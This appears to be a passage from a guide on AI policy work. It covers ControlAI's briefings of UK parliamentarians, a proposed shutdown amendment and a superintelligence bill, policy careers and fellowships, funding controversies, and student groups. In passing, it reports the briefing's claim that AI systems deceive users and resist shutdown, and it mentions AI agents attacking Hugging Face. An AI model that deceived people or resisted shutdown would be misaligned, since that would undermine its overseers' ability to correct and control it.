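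Schiff compared the weekly totals using a statistical model that allows for trends, since totals that both rise over time will look related even if neither affects the other. When public messages about AI rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, members of Congress posted about 1.5 more than their weekly average of between six and seven, an increase of 22%. A similar rise in messages from Congress went with an increase of only 2% in those from the public. Schiff found much the same pattern with a second model, which checked whether activity in one week predicted activity in the next two.

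| Subject of messages | Increase in Congress's messages when public messages rise | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 22% | Yes |
| Innovation and the economy | 20% | Yes |
| Ethics | 13% | No |
| International competition | 4% | No |

Schiff concludes that the public leads Congress's attention to AI in general and to its economic side, but has no special influence on its attention to ethics. The first conclusion is reasonable, though he warns that something else, such as a news event, could have prompted both groups to post. The second is weaker because the difference between the estimates for innovation and ethics is small compared with the uncertainty in each, so the public's influence on the two subjects might be about the same.

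The sample is also unrepresentative of the public. People who use #AI are more likely than most to work in technology or be enthusiastic about it, and only 5% of their messages mentioned ethics. Over the same three years, the share of Congress's messages about AI that mentioned ethics rose from almost none to around half. Members are more likely to have picked up this interest from journalists, researchers and campaigners than from users of the hashtag. These messages all predate ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to what constituents write to their representatives about now.

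### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI, a non-profit, campaigns to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It began approaching British parliamentarians in autumn 2024 with no contacts among them, and about three of its staff did this work. Their leader, Leticia García Martínez, trained in economics, international affairs and philosophy.

In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez reports that she had given 140 introductory briefings by February 2026. She met the parliamentarian in 126 of them and only their staff in the other 14. Members of the House of Commons made up 42% of the total and members of the House of Lords 35%. Most of the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

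Two people from ControlAI usually attend. They explain that when an AI system deceives its users or resists shutdown, no engineer has programmed it to, and that leading experts don't know how to prevent this. García Martínez says parliamentarians were very surprised to hear it. She then asks them to sign a short statement. It cites the Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads who have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, which it says the government has promised.

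The briefing also covers what a parliamentarian could do next. García Martínez began raising this sooner in the conversation after one parliamentarian interrupted her to say they could go home "very aware" and still not know what to do. Supporters have since asked questions in committee, written newspaper articles and spoken in debates, including two in the House of Lords in January 2026.

Much of García Martínez's advice is about earning trust. She gives every party the same message, partly because politicians talk to each other. She admits when a question falls outside her expertise. She also recommends accepting a coffee even when time is short, because a visitor who rushes through a list of points seems to want only a signature. She advises campaigners to know which parts of a policy they could give up before they discuss it. She compares this to putting up a building, where nobody should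 lose the permit over a windowsill.

She had expected Conservative and Labour members to react differently, but found that party mattered less than whether a member had studied computing, worked on environmental problems or had a child in the technology industry. That is to be expected while an issue is new and parties have not told their members what to think.

She says that when ControlAI showed its statement to a few MPs and staffers, they all said that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". ControlAI kept the word, and more than 100 parliamentarians signed. The MPs and staffers were wrong, but ControlAI can't know whether the word gained or lost signatures, because it didn't offer half the parliamentarians a milder version.

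García Martínez says the first ten supporters were the hardest to get, but that after 40 or 50, supporters began introducing their colleagues, more constituents wrote in, and meetings became easier to arrange. Zelizer's finding about shared offices makes this believable. But the totals don't show that recruitment kept speeding up. The campaign had passed 100 supporters by about December 2025 and reported 125 in early May 2026, a gain of about five a month, compared with six or seven a month before. At the end of July, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still put the number at "more than 125".

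### How fast was it?

Two supporters of the campaign, one writing as lgonza, compared it with eight others in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped found. They also let ControlAI comment on a draft. They disclose all this and invite criticism.

They conclude that ControlAI recruited lawmakers at or near the fastest rate in the group, with fewer resources and advantages than any comparable campaign. Of its 125 signatories, 93 sat in Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, so about 46 were MPs. The table uses their figures for campaigns that asked national politicians to back a specific position, and the monthly averages are simple divisions of those figures.

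| Campaign | Politicians who signed | Time taken | All signatories per month | MPs per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125, including about 46 MPs | 16 months | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs | 12 months | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate change law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 192 MPs and 54 peers | 5.5 years | 3.7 | 2.9 |
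| Net Zero Scrutiny Group, against climate policies | About 50 MPs | 3 years | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The other four campaigns are poor comparisons. Two built up the membership of parliamentary groups, one over 15 years and the other over 40. A third recruited local councillors, and the fourth collected pledges from voters.

ControlAI does well in this table if a member of the Welsh legislature counts as much as an MP. Among MPs alone, it was about as fast as Zero Hour and much slower than the People's Pledge or the Big Ask. lgonza and the co-author count from December 2024, but García Martínez says she began briefing parliamentarians that September. Counting from September would reduce ControlAI's overall rate from 7.8 a month to about 6.3.

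ControlAI did not have the fewest resources either. By the two supporters' own figures, Zero Hour had only one or two people working on Parliament, and the Net Zero Scrutiny Group had no staff because it consisted of MPs writing open letters.

There is better support for the claim that ControlAI started with a less familiar cause than the People's Pledge or Zero Hour. Polls showed 61% support for a referendum before the People's Pledge began, and Boris Johnson signed it within ten days. Zero Hour launched after Parliament had already passed a climate law and declared a climate emergency. When ControlAI started, only one serving legislator in the world had signed a statement about extinction from AI. The campaigns chosen for comparison were also well known and fairly successful, which makes the test harder.

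They rate ControlAI's request as demanding, but that is truer of its language about extinction than of the action it asks for. Labour's manifesto had promised binding regulation, so a Labour MP who signed was asking the government to keep its promise, and an opposition MP who signed was pointing out that it had not.

The comparison suggests that a few persistent people without connections can get dozens of politicians to put their names to an unfamiliar concern within two years. lgonza and the co-author claim that further funding for ControlAI's work with lawmakers is among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction, but the comparison doesn't support this, because they would need to know how much the signatures reduce that risk.

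### Who agreed to listen

ControlAI says that about 48.5% of the politicians who had not already supported its cause signed after a meeting. That figure excludes everyone who ignored the invitation. Members who already worry about AI are more likely to accept, so the campaign could not expect half of the remaining MPs to sign if it met them all. In Zelizer's experiment, all 76 legislators agreed to meet him, and he could compare bills they had heard about with bills they had not.

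The 48.5% rate also explains only part of the 125 signatures. ControlAI's staff had held just over 160 meetings by May 2026. Even if every meeting had been with a new and undecided politician, that rate would have produced about 80 signatures. At least a third of the 125 politicians therefore signed some other way, such as by email or before the meeting had properly begun. Constituents' emails account for an estimated five to ten signatures. Some of the other politicians may have followed a colleague's example, and the campaign would still deserve credit for those signatures, but the figures don't show how many would have signed a statement like this no matter who sent it.

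ControlAI could learn more by randomizing its outreach, as Zelizer did. It works in several countries, and in Canada one staff member met about 100 lawmakers in nine months. Before starting in another legislature, it could put the members in random order, approach the first half immediately and the rest six months later, and compare what each half said and did about AI during those six months. It should count everyone it invited, including those who refused. Supporters would talk to colleagues in the other half, so the comparison would probably understate the effect, but it would be much better evidence than a conversion rate.

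### Signatures, bills and ministers

Signing the statement does not oblige a politician to vote for anything, and signatories may want different policies. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who is leading the push for the campaign, told Ahmed that success for her would include serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities and formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat. Another signatory might want to slow the technology down and oppose that investment.

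The campaign has produced some draft law. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment, written with ControlAI's help, to a government cyber security bill. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, co-sponsored it. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or AI system in an emergency that threatened large-scale harm to life, critical infrastructure or national security. It would also require a report on what might cause such an emergency, including the development of superintelligence.

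lgonza and the co-author call this the first time that Parliament has considered binding powers designed for catastrophic AI risk. That is generous, because by their own account the Commons had not yet considered the amendment in May. Its supporters did at least have a text ready four months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which is what Kingdon would advise anyone waiting for a policy window to do.

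In September 2026 Sobel introduced a full bill drafted by ControlAI. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI as ‘toolkit’ developed to support AI* describes its main provisions. The bill would ban the development of AI that could seriously damage national security by bypassing human authorities or making them ineffective, and would require monitoring and restrictions on work leading up to such systems. Offenders could face large fines or prison. The government would also have to seek a worldwide ban.

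Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, a bill from a member who is not a minister. Such bills very rarely become law because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack the government's support, but they can draw attention to an issue and give other legislators a text to copy or criticise. This one would raise the same measurement problem as the chip controls. Officials would have to show that a system could escape human authority, preferably before it did, and would need a definition of the earlier work precise enough to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary ones.

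Ministers control most of what Parliament passes, and they mostly hear from companies. lgonza and a co-author found 530 ministerial meetings related to AI in official records from October 2024 to December 2025. Of these, 314 were at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI policy. Industry outnumbered everyone else there by 8.7 to 1. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings with the department's ministers, while all non-industry groups combined had 28. ControlAI had about one recorded meeting with a minister anywhere in government, and none at that department.

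These counts show who had access, but not what anyone said. A meeting about where to build a data centre counts as much as one about safety law, and ministers are supposed to meet companies that employ people and invest. Companies also don't all want the same rules. Anthropic, for example, supported SB 53 in California. The records leave out informal conversations and meetings with ministers' political advisers. ControlAI rarely appears in ministers' diaries partly because it chose to concentrate on ordinary members of Parliament, although its staff did brief the prime minister's office.

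García Martínez would answer that the campaign must start with ordinary members. She argues that politicians can't deal with a problem until enough of them know about it and know that their colleagues do too. A public signature helps with this in a way that a private conversation can't. She sees the scale of corporate lobbying as a reason to do more of this work. Parliamentarians typically have two to five staff and no time to look for technical papers, so research seldom reaches them unless somebody brings it. She also gives some credit to events outside the campaign, including the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI development.

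That is a sensible account of how an unfamiliar subject reaches Parliament, but a less convincing one of how it becomes law. About 46 MPs make up 7% of the House of Commons, and a government with a majority can ignore that many indefinitely. The Big Ask campaign signed up 64% of MPs, and the government announced a climate bill 18 months after the campaign began. Ahmed reports that Britain's new prime minister has appointed an AI minister who attends cabinet, which gives ControlAI an obvious person to brief next.

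## Careers, degrees and fellowships

A graduate who wants to work on AI policy can join a policymaker's office, a campaign that briefs policymakers, or one of the agencies, think tanks, law firms and companies that later debate the details. The table lists the usual entry-level requirements.

| Route | Useful degrees | Main barriers | How people get hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative staff | Any subject | Low pay, party loyalty | Internships, campaigns, contacts |
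| Government agencies | Policy, law, economics or a technical subject | Citizenship, security clearance, slow hiring | Competitions, graduate schemes, fellowships |
| US state government | Any subject at first, law or policy later | Federal law may override the work | Direct applications, state fellowships |
| Think tanks | Often a master's in policy, economics or international relations | Few junior posts, short contracts | Writing samples, research fellowships |
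| Legal practice and research | Law | Cost and length of training | Firms' student recruitment, work for judges |
| Standards and audit | Accounting, law or engineering | Committee work is usually unpaid | Accountancy firms, nomination by an employer |
| Company policy teams | Law or policy | Employers want experience of government | Contacts from earlier jobs |
| Advocacy | Any subject | Insecure funding | Direct applications, volunteering |
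| Journalism | Any subject | Few secure jobs | Published articles, internships |

### Inside a legislature

A new graduate working in the US Congress usually spends the first year answering phones and letters for one member. In the second year they may become a legislative aide, who reads bills, meets lobbyists and drafts questions for hearings. 80,000 Hours says people commonly start with a member who is active on AI and later move to a committee.

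Many congressional jobs go to people the office already knows. 80,000 Hours says it isn't unusual to have 20 or 30 informal conversations when trying to break into a new part of Washington. Pay is low for an expensive city. In 2022, the House of Representatives set a minimum staff salary of $45,000. The jobs are almost always partisan, so a past donation to one party can rule out working for the other. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and the majority party usually gets most of a committee's staff, so there will be openings for Democratic aides and some Republican aides will lose their jobs.

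British MPs choose their own staff, often through public advertisements. Each MP has so few staff that a 23-year-old researcher may draft questions to ministers within weeks of starting. Members of the European Parliament hire assistants in a similar way, and normally want EU citizens who can work in at least two languages.

### Agencies and state capitals

Junior officials sort the comments on a draft rule, answer companies' questions and prepare briefings for decision-makers. In the United States, the White House appoints the people who set an agency's direction, and they leave when the presidency changes party, while permanent civil servants stay. 80,000 Hours generally advises against starting in a low-level civil service job, because it usually takes a long time to reach a senior one. A master's degree in policy, a law degree or a PhD can let someone start at a higher grade. In February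 2025, President Trump abolished one of the main entry routes for people with these degrees, the Presidential Management Fellows programme, which dated from 1977.

Most federal jobs require US citizenship. Many in defence and intelligence also require a security clearance, which can take many months to obtain. Current use of illegal drugs generally disqualifies an applicant, including marijuana, which is illegal under federal law even in states that allow it.

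State government is easier to enter than federal government. 80,000 Hours recommends California, New York, Texas, Florida and Washington, because states act faster and fewer people compete for the jobs. California's legislature offers paid 11-month fellowships to graduates in any subject. A junior official in Sacramento might now help handle the incident reports that SB 53 requires. However, Congress could override state rules and make some of this work pointless.

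In Britain, the civil service's Fast Stream moves graduates through a series of posts. Its generalist scheme accepts any degree subject, but fewer than one applicant in 20 gets a place. British, Irish, Commonwealth and some other citizens can apply. Posts that need security vetting often require at least five years' residence in the country. People can also apply directly for advertised jobs, including those at the AI Security Institute.

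Permanent officials of the European Union have to pass an open competition. The general competition for graduates requires EU citizenship, a degree in any subject and knowledge of two official EU languages. Candidates who pass only join a list from which departments may recruit. The European Commission's AI Office, which applies the EU's rules on general-purpose models, also hires lawyers, policy specialists and engineers on temporary contracts. Many people begin with one of the Commission's five-month paid traineeships.

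### Outside government

A research assistant at a think tank summarises studies, checks a senior colleague's figures, organises events and may publish a short paper of their own. Many American think tanks hire people who aren't US citizens, so think tank work is the obvious route for foreign graduates. Contractors such as RAND, which does research for federal agencies, are also useful employers for people whose party has just lost power.

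Some research organisations offer short fellowships. GovAI, a British organisation, ran one from January to April 2026 in which each fellow carried out a supervised project on AI governance. Its *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) says the fellows came from varied disciplines and some worked on subjects entirely new to them. GovAI ran a similar programme in Washington that summer, according to its *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026).

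American lawyers take a three-year law degree after their undergraduate degree, and many borrow more than $100,000 to pay for it. They may then spend a year or two assisting a judge or working as a junior in a law firm. Law firm clients ask about contracts, privacy and liability far more often than about catastrophic risks from AI, but the work is still good practice for drafting AI rules. In England, a graduate in any subject can qualify as a solicitor by passing the professional exams and completing two years of legal work.

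A junior auditor compares a company's procedures with a written standard, interviews its staff and records what is missing. Accountancy firms take graduates in most subjects and pay for their training, so a historian could start there and specialise in AI later. The committees that write standards are harder for a beginner to join. In Europe, national standards bodies send delegates to the committee that drafts standards for the EU's AI Act. Most delegates rely on an employer to pay for their time, which large companies can afford more easily than charities.

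Company policy teams follow bills in several countries, reply to public consultations and prepare executives for hearings. They like to hire people who know how a government works, so a job on one of these teams is more often someone's second than their first. The pay is good, but employees have to argue for whatever position the company takes.

Junior campaigners arrange meetings, write briefings and follow up with people who promised to act. The work can be busy and insecure. The Center for AI Policy lobbied Congress for strict laws on advanced AI. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, an essay by a former employee, says the center held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years. The center then ran out of money and closed in 2025.

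A young reporter attends hearings, reads company documents and looks for people inside the companies who will talk. Editors care more about published articles than about degrees. Funded fellowships are scarce. *Tech Policy Press Announces 2026 Fellows* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports more than 2,200 applications for ten places. One of the ten fellows had written about technology and politics for 15 years, so a beginner would probably do better to start at a local or trade publication.

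### How placement fellowships work

A placement fellowship pays a person's salary while they work in a government office or think tank. It helps people without contacts in politics and gives the host an extra worker at no cost.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit in Washington, runs a fellowship for specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reproduces its announcement for 2027. Applicants answer written questions, give references, attend interviews and do a short paid work test. Those selected train part-time and online from January to March while continuing their jobs or studies. They learn how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo, then spend a weekend in Washington meeting a range of policy specialists.

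Matching follows in April and May. Fellows decide which offices to approach, and Horizon introduces them, comments on their applications and helps them prepare for interviews. Most receive more than one offer. Fellows usually start in the summer, and the host directs their work while Horizon pays them.

| Level | Typical experience | Base salary | First term | Possible hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
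| Junior fellow | Under 3 years of work, no PhD | $78,000 | 6 months | Think tanks only |
| Fellow | 3 or more years, or a PhD | $130,000 | 12 months | Agencies, Congress, think tanks |
| Senior fellow | 12 or more years, including leadership | $190,000 or more | 12 months | Agencies, Congress, think tanks |

Each fellow also gets $17,000 in place of benefits and $3,000 for training, and may be able to renew for a second term. The salaries are annual rates, so a junior fellow who stays six months earns about $39,000.

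Horizon does not require a technical degree, and past fellows include historians and lawyers. Competitive applicants need to know a good deal about their chosen technology, which they can show through coursework, policy writing or serious private study. A history student who has written well about chip controls could apply, though as a junior fellow they could work only at a think tank, not in Congress.

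In a job advertisement with a February 2026 deadline, the Horizon Institute for Public Service said it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and was training another 35 for 2026, its largest group so far. It also runs a part-time Career Accelerator with nine months of online training and a personal mentor. Final-year undergraduates can apply, and the La Follette School advertised the program to its students in *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026).

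TechCongress places fellows only in Congress. Its *Where They're Serving* page lists 15 fellows for 2026. Eight work for Democrats, six for Republicans and one for the House Appropriations Committee. Nine have AI among their subjects, and the others cover subjects such as energy, privacy and chip exports. The fellow in Lori Trahan's office works mainly on privacy, although Trahan co-wrote the FRONTIER Act. TechCongress calls all 15 "technologists", so someone who has only studied history or law is unlikely to be chosen.

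Europe has fewer such programmes. The British Parliament's science office hosts doctoral students for about three months. The Talos Fellowship trains people in EU technology policy and places some of them in think tanks.

The Horizon and TechCongress announcements do not give the number of applicants, so readers cannot calculate an acceptance rate from them. The Tech Policy Press figure is a poor substitute because that programme accepts people from anywhere in the world and does not require them to move to Washington.

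### Placement rates and counterfactual effect

Horizon's results look excellent. It gave a placement rate of 100% in its job advertisement. In its announcement for 2027, it reports a rate of "nearly 100%" and says that over 90% of former fellows went on to full-time jobs in policy and government. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an earlier evaluation for donors, put both figures at 100%. Small declines are to be expected as a programme grows.

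None of these figures measures the difference the programme made compared with what would have happened without it. Horizon selects people who want to work in policy and who have done well in interviews and a work test, so some of them would have found policy jobs anyway. The hosts also have an easy decision, since they are offered a trained assistant they don't have to pay.

Suppose Horizon had 70 equally good finalists for 35 places and chose the fellows by lottery. Three years later, 90% of the fellows and 60% of the other finalists are working in policy. The programme has then raised the share by 30 percentage points, or 10 to 11 extra people out of 35. A mid-level fellow costs about $150,000 a year in salary and allowances, so 35 cost about $5.25 million, or roughly $500,000 for each extra person in policy. If only 30% of the other finalists had found policy jobs, the cost per extra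 person would fall to $250,000, but the placement rate would be 100% in both cases.

With 35 people in each group, the margin of error on the 30-point difference would be about 19 points either way. One year's lottery could detect an effect that large, but detecting a 10-point effect would take several years of lotteries. The comparison would miss some benefits, such as a fellow reaching a more useful job two years sooner. It would also miss a downside if a think tank gave a fellow a position that would otherwise have gone to someone just as good.

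Founders Pledge interviewed several current and former fellows, and all of them felt that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. This is some evidence that the fellowship made a difference, but only a few people were interviewed, and they have good reason to be grateful to Horizon. Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge the effect on fellows' careers with confidence.

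### Researchers and advocates

Anyone choosing between a think tank and a campaign may hear that AI governance already has too many researchers. The best-known estimate of the ratio of researchers to advocates comes from the executive director of the Center for AI Policy, who in 2025 used organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles to sort people working on US AI governance by job title. He counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 advocates, or about 3.6 to one. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* suggests that five to one is more realistic, but gives no count of its own.

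The director argued that research on AI governance is useful mainly because it helps advocates, much as a surveyor helps builders. A site with 1,000 builders should have a surveyor, but if only two people are building a house, both should probably put up walls. A paper that lists the risks of publishing model weights changes nothing until someone turns it into a proposal, someone else drafts a bill, an advocate takes it to Congress and Congress passes it. If each of the four steps succeeded half the time, one paper in 16 would lead to a law. He also estimated that the average congressional aide has only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. A July 2026 post, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, similarly argues that good safety practices already exist but nobody is enforcing them.

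The count is rough. It relies on job titles, which don't show when researchers spend part of their time briefing officials, and the director left out government employees and most professors. He was also arguing for more spending on advocacy while his own organisation was losing its funding. But he published his method, and reclassifying a few people would not close the gap.

However, a ratio of three researchers to each advocate doesn't show which kind of work is more useful. That seems to depend on whether a policy lacks sound proposals or people to promote them. Protection for whistleblowers needs little more research, while nobody yet has a test that auditors could rely on to determine whether a model is safe. The Center for AI Policy's own successes required both research and advocacy. It persuaded three congressional offices to change draft bills, for example to make safety officials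 financially independent, but someone first had to work out the changes.

Funders had reason to be cautious, because a clumsy campaign can turn AI into a partisan issue or help pass a bad law, while a useless paper only wastes money. The former employee admits that the organisation hired too quickly, lacked technical expertise and lost two founding staff members after disagreements about its direction. The essay says "we don't really know" whether the work had any impact.

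More money has gone into politics since that count. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (February 2026) reported that Public First, a group supporting candidates who want stricter oversight of AI, aimed to raise $50 million and had a $20 million pledge from Anthropic. Its main opponent, Leading the Future, already had $50 million from technology investors and executives and planned to spend up to $125 million. Much of this money pays for election advertisements, some of which don't mention AI. Even if the advertisements help elect sympathetic legislators, someone still has to explain policy details, such as an audit clause, to their aides.

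The 2025 estimate is decent evidence that the safety movement employed few advocates, but weak evidence about how many it should employ. The former employee knew of more than ten fellowships for AI safety researchers and none that led directly into advocacy. A student drawn to advocacy may find few formal ways in, and will have to judge whether an employer's funding is likely to last.

### Who pays the fellows

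Politico's October 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The foundation has close ties to effective altruism and gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It had set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first group of Horizon fellows. Three senators who were leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow in their office.

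US law allows non-profits to pay people who work in Congress and federal agencies. Critics objected that the donors funding these fellows had views on the laws the fellows might help write, and possibly financial interests in them. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that people in this network would promote licences for advanced AI, which only the largest companies could easily obtain. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought fellows should not work on issues where their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of a congressional ethics office, called for full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

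Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk, or send fellows to particular offices. Some host offices said that their fellows worked under supervision and that the senator made the decisions. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to his philanthropic work. But Politico also found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy added that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

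A later article, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, reported that Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. Two Horizon fellows had worked on export controls, which many effective altruists support. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office did not say whether the fellow had helped with it. According to a source close to Horizon, the fellows disagree with one another about export controls and effective altruism.

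The Banks case shows how hard it is to prove influence. A senator who already wants tighter limits on chip sales to China has good reason to choose a fellow who understands chips, so the senator's views may have led to the fellow's selection rather than resulted from the fellow's work. A researcher would need to compare similar offices with and without fellows and record what each senator thought before the fellow arrived.

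Donors can have influence even if they give no instructions and every fellow is independent. By paying for specialists in AI and biotechnology, they give busy offices free help with those subjects but not with housing or pensions. They also support some of the organisations whose research a fellow might read. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) found that, of several well-funded AI think tanks that had recently opened in Washington, most had links to effective altruism.

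Congress could avoid many of the conflicts of interest that come with donor-funded fellows by hiring its own specialists, as it did at the Office of Technology Assessment. Zwetsloot told Politico he hoped fellowships like his would one day be unnecessary. In the meantime, offices could publish who pays each fellow and keep fellows away from bills that would directly benefit a donor's investments. Turning the fellows away would leave many offices more dependent on company lobbyists, who also have a financial interest.

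By September 2026 the dispute had spread well beyond fellowships. The Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused the movement of trying to force the military into submission. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as a way to discredit wider public concern before it leads to laws. The tactic may not be working, since a poll found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

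*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an article in the student newspaper The Stanford Review, alleges that a network of donors and advocacy groups planned a campaign for a slowdown and used the attack on Hugging Face to promote it. Much of its evidence is shared donors, past jobs and political donations. These show that many of the people know one another, which is normal in a small field, but they don't show that anyone planned the campaign in advance. Even so, students can expect some employers in the Trump administration to look closely at who has funded them.

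### Is a long career too slow?

Someone who joins the civil service at 22 may be well over 30 before they run a team. If AI systems change greatly within months, the most important decisions may come before they reach that position. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* says that many funders behave as if transformative AI were decades away, although it might arrive within five years.

Some junior people have influence much sooner than that, such as legislative staff who have only days to analyse a bill, as happened with SB 53. Rules also create work for years after they pass. Illinois's audits of frontier developers will require people to read the results, and they start in 2028, when many of today's students will have graduated.

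Horizon has added some quicker routes. fundsforNGOs' *Apply Now for AI Rapid Response Fellowship (US)* (2026) advertised one-year posts in federal offices, which Horizon aims to fill as soon as possible, but these are for experienced professionals, not students. The Career Accelerator is more accessible. One participant reported moving into policy within months after expecting it to take years, although Horizon chose which testimonials to publish.

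The harder question for many students is whether to spend three more years on a law degree or a PhD. Suppose a graduate who starts work now does one unit of useful work a year, and one who first studies for *d* years then does *m* units a year. If useful work is possible for only *T* years from now, the two choices come out equal when

T = m × (T − d), or T = m × d / (m − 1)

A three-year degree that makes someone 50% more effective achieves more than starting work now only if the important decisions continue for more than nine years from now. If the degree doubles their effectiveness, the threshold is six years. Someone who expects those decisions to be over in five years should start work now in either case, while someone who expects them to continue for 20 years should take the degree.

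Nobody knows *T*, and the formula leaves out debt, enjoyment and the chance of being wrong about *m*. It also treats the choice as final, but a graduate could spend a year in a state legislature and then decide about law school, knowing more about the work and a little more about how fast AI is moving. Dropping out of a degree is harder to reverse, and if AI takes longer than expected, many senior government jobs will still require one.

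## Student groups and courses for non-technical students

A student who can't decide between a job and law school can try out AI policy with little commitment by joining a university group or taking a short course. These programmes have grown quickly, largely with donors' money, but few have checked carefully whether they change what participants go on to do.

### What groups and courses offer

Open talks require the least commitment from students, who don't have to prepare and can leave when they like. Organisers hope some will come back for something more demanding. In spring 2026, talks held by Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative, a student group in Atlanta, drew a median of about 45 people in person. Some speakers explained technical papers they had worked on. Audiences found these talks hard to follow, so the group now wants more talks on why AI safety matters.

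A reading group brings the same few people together every week, which gives them time to ask basic questions and argue. BAIST, the group at Brown University, sets aside about an hour of each policy session for reading and an hour for discussion, so members have no homework. Memo-writing programmes are harder work because each student chooses a policy problem, drafts a recommendation and revises it after comments. Students who finish have a writing sample to show a think tank.

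In a tabletop exercise, people play officials, company executives and others in an invented crisis, and take turns deciding what to do. They have to act on incomplete information and deal with the other players' responses, which is hard to learn from a reading list. In the 2024–25 academic year, the Georgia Tech group ran one for faculty and staff, using an AI Futures Project exercise it had adapted for people with little technical knowledge. It was one of the few activities that attracted senior faculty, although they thought the game's conditions were ridiculous.

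At site visits and conferences, students see what policy jobs involve and meet people who do them. Students whose university has no group can take a course online. BlueDot Impact began in 2021 as reading groups in Cambridge and says it has trained more than 10,000 people. Most start with its course on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Each of its main courses takes 25 to 40 hours, either in one intensive week or part-time. Its *Frontier AI Governance* course is open to people from law, economics, diplomacy and journalism, and does not require an earlier course. There is also a free two-hour introduction for people with no technical background.

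Running a group takes money and experience, which students rarely have. Pathfinder, a fellowship run by the non-profit Kairos, offers funding and a mentor to students who organise AI safety or AI policy groups. Kairos took over the funding of these groups from Coefficient Giving in 2025. According to Kairos (2026), Pathfinder has grown from 15 organisers a semester to more than 100. Coefficient Giving has since given Kairos $50 million for two years of work across all its programmes, and Kairos plans to start more groups as part of that work. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which Kairos funds to find people willing to start groups, counts groups at only 37 of the top 100 US universities.

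### A semester at George Washington University

In January 2026, a student in his last semester at George Washington University started a group called the AI Policy Accelerator, three blocks from the White House. He later published a frank account of how it went. He had planned to study political science but graduated in mathematics, and he took BlueDot's governance course along the way.

The founder believes that AI could cause human extinction, but members didn't have to agree with him or have any view on AI. He thought a broad group would reach more people, and hoped that some who came for other reasons would start to care about catastrophic risk. The group was nonpartisan and tried to balance its speakers.

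He set it up inside the campus branch of the Alexander Hamilton Society, which prepares students for careers in foreign policy. Pathfinder provided a mentor from a Washington think tank and most of the money. The semester cost a few thousand dollars at most, much of it for food. Finding five fellow organisers and publicising the group took until late February, about a third of the way through the semester.

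Staff from the Horizon Institute and TechCongress gave careers advice, and Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute lectured on who should govern AI. Members spent three hours at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, including 45 minutes with one of the main writers of its guidance on managing AI risks. In April, the founder and seven students from around the country held a four-day conference in Washington for 35 students, with speakers from RAND and other think tanks.

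The founder had privately written down four goals at the start, which made it harder to redefine success afterwards.

| Goal | Result |
|---|---|
| At least 20 active members | About 50 students came at least once, and about a dozen came regularly |
| At least 4 major events | 5 |
| At least 4 members in technology policy or think-tank roles | 3 reported one, and 3 more were waiting to hear |
| At least 5 members with published papers | 5 |

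The five papers came from the writing programme, which disappointed him. Twelve people signed up for eight weekly workshops of 90 minutes, and five finished. Members missed sessions or arrived without doing the work, and several rushed their memos at the end. Of the two memos he thought best, one argued for reversing San Francisco's ban on AI rent-pricing software, and the other proposed using language models to help US intelligence agencies avoid forecasting failures. Most of the memos avoided the topic of catastrophic risk.

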